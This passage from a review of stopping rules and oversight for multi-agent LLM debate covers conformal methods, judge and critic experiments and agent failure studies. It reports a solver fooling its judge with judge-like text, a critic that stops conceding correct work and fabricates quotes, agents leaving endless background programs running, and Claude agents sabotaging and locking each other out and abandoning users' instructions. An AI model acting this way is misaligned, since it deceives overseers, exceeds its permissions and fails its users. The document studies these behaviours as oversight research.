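The same experiments show the danger of stopping a debate once the agents agree. Of the 1,963 questions on which the agents first disagreed, 469 (23.9%) ended in agreement on a wrong answer, with the share ranging from 12% in mathematics to 35% in law. More than half of the 469 (278) had reached wrong consensus after just one round. Including questions on which the agents agreed on a wrong answer from the start, a rule that stops at consensus would have accepted wrong answers to 586 of the 4,158 test questions (14.1%).

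Wang and colleagues designed a method called Conformal Social Choice to decide which answers a system should act on and which it should send to a person.

1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and a program averages them. The pooled probability of option $y$ from $N$ agents is $P(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \pi_i(y)$, where $\pi_i(y)$ is agent $i$'s probability.
2. For each of $n$ calibration questions, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of the correct answer. A high score means that the agents had nearly dismissed the right answer.
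3. The program sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the overseer will accept.
4. For a new question, the set contains every option whose pooled probability is at least $1-\hat q$.
5. If the set has one member, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole case.

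With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the threshold, which puts the correct answer in the set. Statisticians call this chance "coverage". It holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, although poor probabilities make the sets larger.

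In the next example, all three agents choose A, and the options that the table leaves out have a probability of zero.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Whether the system acts or a person decides depends on the subject. After three rounds, Wang and colleagues' calibration at a 5% error rate set the cutoff for including an option in the set at 0.26 in mathematics, 0.027 in physics and 0.003 in law. In mathematics the set contains only A, so the system acts. In physics it contains A and B, and in law all three options, so in both subjects a person decides despite the unanimous vote. If agent 3 had dissented with a probability of 0.80 for B, the pooled probability of B would have been 0.28, which is above the mathematics cutoff, so a person would have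 decided in mathematics too.

The cutoff in law is so low because the agents were often confidently wrong there. To contain the correct answer 95% of the time, the sets had to include options the agents had almost ruled out. On average, they contained 6.9 of the ten options, too many to help a human reviewer much.

The average size of the set also suggests whether debate is still useful in a subject. In physics it fell from 2.09 options before the debate to 1.26 after one round, then stayed there. In health it fell from 3.73 to 3.53 and then rose to 4.13 by the third round, probably because the agents had become more confident in their wrong answers. On this evidence, an overseer could stop after one round in both subjects.

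### How many wrong answers it catches

At a 5% error rate, the method flagged 480 of the 586 cases of wrong consensus after the third round (81.9%). It also needlessly flagged about 1,095 of the 3,434 cases of correct consensus (31.9%). A person who reviewed every flagged consensus would find an error in about three cases out of ten. About 4% of the unanimous answers it didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

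Results differ widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. The last column gives the share of all questions that the system would resolve without a person if it stopped as soon as the set had one member.

| Subject | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged | Resolved without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 34.2% |
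| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% |

In law, the method flagged nearly every answer, right or wrong, so a flag gives almost no information about an individual case. It resolved only about 30 law questions before the last round. It was right on 90.0% of them, compared with 67.9% for consensus stopping, which resolved far more. The method was more accurate because it had picked easier questions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and not because it had improved the agents' reasoning.

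Mathematics has the opposite problem, because the agents' majority was already right 94% of the time and accepting nearly everything comes close to the 95% target. The method accepted 31 of the 35 cases of wrong consensus because they fit within its error allowance. An overseer who needs to catch rare mistakes in a subject the agents usually get right must allow a much lower error rate or use a different check.

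Simple thresholds did nearly as well as the conformal method. A rule that acts only when the leading option has a pooled probability of at least 0.95 flagged 79.4% of wrong consensus and 26.8% of correct consensus. It would miss about 15 more errors than the conformal method but require about 175 fewer unnecessary human reviews. In mathematics, it caught 60% of wrong consensus. Two thresholds tuned on the calibration set, one for the leading probability and one for entropy, also caught about 80% overall, with slightly more false alarms than the conformal method.

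The conformal method adds a list of plausible answers for the reviewer and a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. The guarantee held up well in the main experiment, where coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across subjects and rounds. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with Amazon's Nova Pro and calibrated again, coverage in physics was only 90.5% to 92.6%, a larger shortfall than repeated random splits of the main data usually produced. Coverage is therefore worth checking on a further set of questions after any change of model.

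### Why neither guarantee fully covers a live debate

Wald's error rates assume that each score is new evidence, but the agents' errors become less independent as they read one another's messages. Suppose three agents are stuck at AAB and repeat themselves, and the judge, reading almost the same text each round, keeps giving a score of 0.60. That score is about 2.4 times as likely if the agents have converged as if they have not. The rule multiplies its running total by this ratio each round, reaches 36 after the fourth, and declares a consensus. Because it has counted one observation four times, it reports a deadlock to the human overseer as a consensus.

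Morandi simulated weaker forms of this problem. When the correlation between successive scores was 0.41, the two error rates were 4.4% and 4.8%, still below the 5% target. When it was 0.6, they were 6.5% and 7.2%. These increases are modest, but the simulations used the same invented curves, and the correlation could be close to 1 in a debate where nobody says anything new.

The test also assumes that one explanation is true throughout, but agents in a successful debate start out apart and then converge. Their early disagreement therefore keeps counting against a consensus after they have resolved it. With the curves from the worked example, a first score of 0.40 subtracts 1.34 and a second score of 0.80 adds 3.69. The total is 2.36, so the debate continues, although a first score of 0.80 would have ended it at once.

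The conformal guarantee doesn't need independent rounds, but it holds only for a round the overseer chose in advance. Stopping at the first round whose set has a single member breaks the guarantee, because the overseer is then selecting for sets that look certain. Suppose B is the correct answer to each of 100 questions, and the system produces four sets per question, one after the opening answers and one after each of three rounds. Each time, the set contains both A and B for 95 questions and only A for the other five, so coverage is 95% at every point. If the five are different questions each time, an overseer who stops at the first single-member set accepts the wrong answer on 20 questions, and coverage falls to 80%.

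Habib and Shihab's *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) generalizes this example to $L$ stopping points, which reduce coverage from $1-\alpha$ to $1-L\alpha$. They also measured the effect in language classifiers that can answer from an early layer of the network instead of running every layer. Stopping at a promising layer reduced coverage to 81.4%, against a target of 90%. The loss in debates may be smaller if the sets from successive rounds fail on the same hard questions. Wang and colleagues make no coverage claim for the version that stops early. Their figure of 81.9% doesn't apply to it either, because some of the errors flagged after the third round would already have been accepted in an earlier one.

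### Guarantees that allow for early stopping

One repair is to divide the error allowance among the possible stopping points. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that gather information over several turns, and gives some turns a larger share than others. With four stopping points and a total allowance of 5%, equal shares would be 1.25% each. An allowance that small can leave most of the options in the set. In Wang and colleagues' results at 1%, the average set after three rounds contained 8.3 of the ten options in physics and 9.2 in law, and no law question ever produced a single-member set.

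Habib and Shihab avoid splitting the allowance. Applied to a debate, their method would record the lowest pooled probability the correct answer reached in each calibration debate and use those values to set one cutoff for all rounds. In a live debate, any option that fell below the cutoff would be permanently removed. The set of remaining options could then only shrink, so stopping early could not lose a correct answer that the final set would have kept.

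In the language classifiers, this restored coverage to 90.1% and increased the average set from 1.22 to 1.41 labels. The sets would probably grow more in debates, because when a lone dissenter is right, the correct answer often starts with a low pooled probability. Enough such cases in the calibration set would lower the cutoff and enlarge the sets for every question.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) replaces Wald's test with a bet. The method draws repeated answers from one model and is meant to stop once a single answer clearly has more than half of the model's probability. For each answer that appears, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at even odds that the next draw will repeat that answer. If the answer's true share is half or less, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever multiplying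 the money by 20 is at most 5%, however often the overseer checks.

Because several answers may appear, the program divides the 5% among them, and the first answer must multiply the gambler's money by 40 to be certified. If the gambler always stakes half the money, ten repeats in a row are enough, since $1.5^{10}$ is about 58. The guarantee requires independent draws from a model that doesn't change, so it doesn't apply to the later rounds of a debate. An overseer could still use the program on opening answers from one model to decide whether to hold a debate. However, as Singh and Chowdhury point out, the program certifies that an answer is the model's most likely one, and if the model is confidently mistaken, its wrong answer will be certified quickly.

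*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for debates that allows for dependent rounds and early stopping. After each round, the system finds the past debates that were most similar at that stage in the leading option's pooled probability and its margin over the runner-up. It calculates how often those debates had the right answer, subtracts allowances for chance and for imperfect matches, and acts if the result is high enough. If the result is too low in every round, the system escalates the case after the last one.

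The guarantee holds only if the allowance for imperfect matches is large enough and the two numbers capture nearly everything in the transcript that bears on correctness. The second condition is doubtful in a debate, since neither number shows whether a dissenter has just found an error. The allowance for chance also weakens the guarantee. Even if the 512 most similar past debates had all reached the right answer, the system could conclude at most that the current answer has a 92% chance of being right.

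The experiments therefore used very large error budgets. On MMLU-Pro, the system could act automatically and be wrong on up to 38% of questions, although accepting every final answer would have been wrong on only about 16%. The system acted on 71% of questions and was right on 93.9% of those, far better than its guarantee. A simple probability threshold, tuned to act equally often, was right on 93.8% of the questions it acted on.

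An overseer who mainly wants a trustworthy error rate can get one more directly by fixing the whole procedure, including the halting rule, and running it on new questions with known answers. If the system acts on 59 of them without a mistake, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its automatic decisions on similar questions are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 decisions without a mistake. Each complete debate counts as one observation, so the test requires no assumption about how the rounds depend on one another. Once the system is in use, people should also check a random sample of the answers it acts on, because reviewing only the escalated cases would never reveal a wrong consensus that the system had accepted.

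## Experiments with judges and critics

When a judge settles a debate, experimenters can measure the value of a round by checking whether the judge is right more often after it. They can also let the judge decide when to stop and see how well that works.

### Judges who pay for each round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people to judge debates about science-fiction stories they had not read. The two debaters had read the story, defended different answers to a question about it, and could show the judge short quotes. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or paid for another round. The judge's score was

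$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising $p$ from 80% to 83% is worth about one round, so the score rewards a judge for continuing only while the disagreement is productive.

Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues tried both set-ups with human experts and with GPT-4.

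| Set-up | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Gain in $\log_2 p$ per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human adviser | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 adviser | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

The average gain from a round was larger than the 0.05 penalty for it only in human debates. In the other three set-ups, the average judge would have scored better by giving each answer 50% and stopping at once, for a score of −1. Judges of GPT-4 debates were usually right, but confident mistakes lower the score sharply. These judges also lost points for rounds that partly repeated old material, since 35% of what the GPT-4 debaters quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

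Some judges of human debates made the opposite error and stopped too early. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after switching sides, before either debater could answer their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, but they didn't test this. They also looked for early stopping only among the wrong verdicts (about 24 of 154), so the figures don't show how often a judge who stopped after one round was right. A judge's confidence is not a safe signal to stop either, since judges who were at least 95% sure were right in only 88% of human debates.

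### Longer debates rarely help

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions but had language models debate for up to six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after the second round, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time. However, GPT-4-Turbo rated the wrong debater's arguments lower as the rounds went on, which suggests the opposite.

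They still used three rounds in their main experiments, so that each debater could criticise the other in the second round and respond to criticism in the third. When the judge could question a single adviser, accuracy rose with extra rounds. The judge's questions may explain this improvement, since they can direct the next round towards whatever is still unclear.

Later comparisons mostly found that the length of a debate made no difference. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and found that the number of turns had little effect. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compared two turns with four. With four, the score fell from 1.39 to 1.37 when the debaters took turns and rose from 1.38 to 1.42 when they wrote simultaneously.

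In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver's defence. Removing the rebuttals that followed left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so further argument added almost nothing once the judge had checked the critic's first objection.

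In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less themselves when a critic was present. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, judges checked the solution themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. More rounds would not have fixed either problem. An overseer can test for both before running any debates by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's on past cases and reading a sample of verdicts.

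### When a rebuttal is worth having

Extra turns may matter more when developers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text made to look like the judge's own, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6% and held up as training continued.

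Letting the solver answer the critic brought no further benefit with this judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the rebuttal did help, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved without one. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, where they repeatedly selected the outputs that a judge preferred. Where this led to outputs that exploited the judge's weaknesses, adding rounds reduced the problem. A round that changes few verdicts on ordinary arguments may therefore still be useful against arguments designed to win.

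For human judges, recent evidence supports holding a debate but doesn't show how long it should be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three turns per debater raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and those who started out less confident benefited more. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% on claims about COVID-19, while advice from one side left it slightly lower. The first experiment fixed the debate's length, so one turn might have done as well as three. Among its model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

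When several models judge a case, they should vote before they debate it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, split votes on a panel of model judges helped flag wrong decisions before debate. After one round of debate, accuracy had barely changed, but every wrong decision was unanimous. Of the judges that changed their verdict, 96% moved to the majority view. Showing judges the other verdicts without any reasons produced about nine tenths of the rise in unanimity.

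*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports much larger benefits from debate between judges. Accuracy rose by 32 percentage points when the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated the far stronger GLM-5.1, though pairs of strong judges gained at most five points. But the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as "A" and didn't log how often this happened, so some of the gain may come from verdicts that only became readable later.

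### Naming a test that would settle the dispute

Suppose two agents disagree about whether a mathematics problem meets its specification, which requires the answer to be a whole number. They could settle the dispute by solving the problem instead of arguing for several rounds about how clear it is. An answer of 7.5, for example, would show that the problem doesn't meet the specification.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a protocol called collaborative debate. Two agents look for errors in a text that another model wrote, and debate only if their first verdicts differ. In every turn, each agent must name two to four checks that would settle the question and say whether each side passes or fails them. It must also quote its evidence, acknowledge the other agent's strongest correct point, admit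 one way its own argument could be wrong, and state its confidence. A separate call to one of the two models then gives the final verdict.

The protocol is less strict than it sounds. The agents report the results of the checks themselves, and a program verifies only that their quotes match the source word for word. The agents are told that repetition will be penalized, but the judge's published instructions don't mention any penalties. No rule ends the debate once a check has settled it.

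Chen and colleagues compared this collaborative protocol with competitive debate, in which each agent tries to win, and consensus-seeking debate, in which agents revise towards agreement. They used the F2 score, which penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, collaborative debate averaged 83.5, consensus-seeking debate 82.1, GPT-4o-mini alone 81.0 and competitive debate 62.1.

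However, about 62% of the texts contained errors, so a program that flagged every text as wrong would score about 89, higher than any debate protocol averaged in the main experiments. The scores therefore give little evidence that the settling tests resolved disputes correctly.

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the protocol to see what each contributed. Dropping the quotes, the confidence statements and the admissions of possible error lowered the average score only from 86.2 to 85.6, and the score rose on one of the three tasks. They never removed the settling tests, so the ablation doesn't show what those contribute.

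The results for longer debates are clearer. Competitive debate got worse with more rounds, while collaborative debate stayed about the same. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics with two small models, accuracy under competitive debate was 88.4% with a budget of four model calls, 47.4% with eight and 56.4% with sixteen. Accuracy under collaborative debate stayed between 90.0% and 90.6%, no better than one of the models achieved alone.

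Chen and colleagues explain the decline with game theory. Agents that only want to win may send messages that carry no information about the truth. But a perfect judge would ignore such messages and lose nothing, so a fall of about 40 points means either the arguments misled the judge or something else went wrong, such as the program misreading answers. Their proof that collaborative debate is better is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcome of collaborative debate, which largely builds the ranking into the definitions.

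An overseer can still sensibly ask the debaters for a test that would settle the dispute, provided someone else runs it. Running such a test usually takes less effort than another round of debate. If neither side can name one, further argument may not help, as with obfuscated arguments, where neither side can locate the flaw.

### The critic's trade-off

A critic that objects more readily can catch more real faults, but it will also raise more false objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Saunders, McAleese and others in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems.

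Chen and colleagues published scores from which the size of the trade-off can be calculated. One of their tasks used 140 mathematics problems written by GPT-4, of which 87 broke their specification or contained another error and 53 were sound. The table covers debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B.

| Reviewer | Flawed problems caught (of 87) | Sound problems flagged (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
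| GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 44 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 67 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 15 |
| Competitive debate | 56 | 28 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 86 | 48 |
| Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 |

Collaborative debate caught every flaw, but only by flagging 135 of the 140 problems. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen have almost the same F1 score, which weights catching errors and avoiding false alarms equally, yet they would behave very differently in a critique loop that ends when the critic approves the work. GPT-4o-mini approved only 9 of the 53 sound problems, so if each review were independent, a sound draft would need about six reviews on average to pass. With DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, it would need 1.4, but 15% of flawed drafts would also pass on the first review, compared with 2% for GPT-4o-mini. In practice, the reviews wouldn't be independent, and a critic that made the same mistaken objection every time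 would never approve the draft.

The critic's objections also become less reliable as the work improves. At the start, when 62% of the problems are flawed, 66% of GPT-4o-mini's objections are correct. If revision reduced the share of flawed problems to 10% and the critic behaved as before, only about 12% of its objections would be correct. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of correct objections would fall from 83% to 25%. An overseer who orders another revision after every objection will therefore spend a growing share of the budget on faults that don't exist, and each unnecessary revision could introduce a real one.

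Training can make a critic less willing to concede that a solution is correct. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct work. Instead, it complained about ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It also made up quotations when arguing before the weakened judge.

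Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every case. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could agree with a solution and still win, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers. Before using a critic's approval to end a loop, an overseer should check whether the critic ever approves anything. A few dozen pieces of work already known to be sound are enough for this check.

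### When to stop revising

Suppose a model is writing a function that gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A critic has instructions to name the most important flaw in each draft, so it always names one. A program runs ten tests on every draft.

| Draft | What the critic had asked for | Change in the text | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | (none) | 8 |
| 2 | Handle empty baskets | Large | 9 |
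| 3 | Rename a variable | Small | 9 |
| 4 | Shorten a comment | Small | 9 |
| 5 | Include orders of exactly $50 | Small | 10 |
| 6 | Reword another comment | Small | 10 |
| 7 | Split the function in two | Large | 10 |

A loop that waits for the critic's approval would continue past draft 7, although nothing important has improved since draft 5. A rule that stops after two small changes in a row would end at draft 4, with the mistake about $50 orders still in place. Stopping when all the tests pass would end the loop at draft 5, which is the right result here.

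Shrivastava tested the first two of these rules in the experiment with a Writer and a Critic, whose questions required combining facts from several passages. To measure how much a draft had changed, a program turned each draft into a list of 384 numbers, $e_t$, that represents its meaning. The distance between successive drafts is

$$d_t=1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1}),$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The loop stopped once the distance had been below 0.06 twice in a row. In the run about Cypress and Ajuga, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft.

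The paper also proves that the loop always ends. A fail-safe stops it after a fixed maximum number of rounds, whatever the other signals show. Any loop with a round limit has the same guarantee, which does not cover the quality of the final draft. An earlier version of the project included a claim that the drafts must converge to a fixed point, but Shrivastava withdrew that claim as unsupported. In the experiments, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs.

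The next table compares the halting rules with running all six rounds on the 60 test questions. Quality is again scored from 0 to 1.

| Halting rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Two similar drafts in a row | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
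| Approval, similarity or no gain in quality | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

Waiting for the Critic's approval saved no tokens, because the loops ran to the limit of six rounds. Of the three rules that respond to the drafts or the Critic, the combined rule stopped soonest, but it used more than twice as many tokens as running every round, because a model had to score each draft for quality. Stopping when drafts became similar saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more with similar quality. None of the differences in quality is statistically clear. As Shrivastava points out, many of these questions need only a short answer that the first draft can supply, so the results may not apply to long documents that improve over many drafts.

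Similarity and tests measure different things. In the delivery function, the small change in draft 5 fixed a mistake, while the large one in draft 7 fixed nothing. Where a program can run tests, as in the code-revision loop that Hammar and colleagues studied, their results are a better signal than similarity. Similarity is mainly useful for prose, where there may be no tests to run, though a fixed limit may work just as well.

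But tests can be incomplete. If none of the tests had tried an order of exactly $50, the loop would have stopped at draft 2 with the mistake in place, just as a solver can confirm a result that ignores one of the requirements. Debate transcripts also revealed cases in BigCodeBench, a published set of programming tasks, where the tests didn't match the written specification. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* introduces an audited version of the benchmark.

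An overseer can combine the two kinds of evidence by asking the critic to support each objection with a test. Another revision is worthwhile if the test follows from the specification and the current draft fails it. If the critic can't supply such a test after a set number of attempts, the overseer ends the loop. Under this rule, the request to include $50 orders would justify a new draft, but the requests to reword comments would not.

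## Observations of agent systems at work

Most experiments described so far used short questions with known answers. When agents write software, search the web or look after a server, a run can last for hours, and there is often no answer key. Researchers studying such runs rely on traces, which are complete logs of the agents' messages and actions.

### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,600 traces from seven systems in which several agents share a task. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, assign agents roles at a software company. Human experts first read about 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Several of them labelled the same traces independently, compared results and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected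 by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

Four of the 14 failures correspond to the two halting errors.

| Failure | What happens | Share of labelled failures | Related halting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have already completed | 15.7% | Too late |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that it is time to stop | 12.4% | Too late |
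| Premature termination | Agents stop before they have shared what they need or met the goal | 6.2% | Too early |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has contributed | 1.9% | Too early |

Ignoring another agent causes the same loss as stopping the debate, because a correct objection then has no effect on the result.

The failures in which agents run on make up 28.1% of the labels, and the other two make up 8.1%. Part of that gap exists because some failures are easier to see in a trace. A repeated step is obvious, but a reader can recognise a premature ending only by knowing what the task still required, and an agent that disagrees without saying so leaves nothing to label. The shares also count failures without weighing how much harm each one does. A repeated web search may waste a cent, while an early ending may lose the whole task. Much of the repetition probably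 involves no disagreement, since an agent can redo a finished step without anyone objecting.

The way developers set up a team affects when it stops. With the same underlying model, ChatDev was more likely to run too long and MetaGPT to stop too early. But in some ChatDev traces, the product officer agent ended discussions with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the requirements. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, the share of programs that worked rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A separate change raised it to 40.6% by letting work end only when the technology officer agent confirmed that it had passed every review, or when it reached a maximum number of passes. The test had only about 30 programs, so the gains amount to three and five more successes, and the changes affected more than the halting rule.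 Still, this is rare evidence that deciding who may end a discussion can improve the work.

Later researchers have found limits to the catalogue. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private record of the conversation instead of sharing one. It finds no counterpart to step repetition among these agents, but they still ignore input, for example when one delegates a job and then fails to use the result. An overseer of such agents may therefore lose repetition, the most visible warning sign, while dissenters still risk being ignored.

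The catalogue also has no specific label for cases where a correct dissenter gives in. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view. The only label that fit was the broad one for communication failures, so counting the labels would not show how often this happens.

### An endless loop that had a human in it

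An overseer watching a live run can misread it even when the pattern seems clear. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord. The owner of two agents saw them replying to each other without end, panicked and shut one down. But a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The agents weren't in a loop, and the owner could have stopped the exchange by asking that person to leave them alone.

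The researchers then tried to cause a real loop in four ways.

1. They asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It checked for about three minutes, at growing intervals, and stopped.
2. They asked it to record the time of each check in one of the files it was watching. It started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the set-up was complete.
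3. They asked two agents to compare notes. One mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but sorted out the confusion within about six minutes and ended the conversation.
4. They told both agents to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days.

The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as the debates that Liu and colleagues measured would use on eight exam questions. Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a conversation uses. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for. Because the conversation was not repetitive, a rule that halts agents when they stop producing new content would have let them continue.

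The difference between the first attempt and the last lies in the instructions. The phrase "until nothing had changed" sets a stopping rule, whereas requiring agents to end every message with a question prevents a natural ending. An overseer who suspects a loop should read the agents' instructions before judging their messages.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

Instructions can also create a conflict that no discussion will settle. In each run of an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server. Each copy had instructions to use a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). None started with any information about the others. The researchers did 120 runs with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

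With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. The researchers sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

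With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

The final outcome doesn't show how the agents reached it. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by locking out the others, then undid the lockout and negotiated. The researchers counted these runs as truces. An overseer who checked between the lockout and its reversal would have found a quiet server and might have concluded that the conflict was over.

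A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In many runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which is proper escalation. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to compare the program's performance in each language. In one, the Rust agent reasoned privately that its language would probably win and that it should avoid appearing to choose measurements that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

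By most measures in the earlier sections, that contest was an exemplary debate, because the agents agreed on a test, ran it and accepted the result. The test showed which version ran best, but two of the three users had not asked about that. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that agreement among the agents can't be used to judge whether they have done what their users wanted.

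This deadlock came from the instructions. One program on one server could not be written in three languages, and better arguments for Rust would not have changed what the other two users wanted. Only someone with authority over the tasks could resolve the conflict, by choosing a language or giving each user a separate copy. An overseer usually has to estimate whether a debate is deadlocked, but here one who read the three instructions side by side could have known before the first message that no outcome would satisfy them all. That check takes little effort and is worth making before the debate starts.

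Calling an agent the boss does not give it authority. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. In some groups, the prompt named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. The commentary plausibly suggests that this was because the chief executive existed only as a line in a prompt and could not cancel another agent's work, control the budget or refer an unclear instruction to a person.

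The same groups show that a log without disputes may come from agents that resolve their differences or from agents that avoid working on the same thing. With 80 agents, the two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged their changes.

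The incompatible-goals experiment can't show how often such conflicts arise in working systems. The researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave every agent full control of the server, and all the agents were Claude models. Anthropic's report says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the design but doesn't describe the cases. The 98% is therefore an estimate only of how Mythos 5 ends this particular conflict.

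### Counting stalled steps

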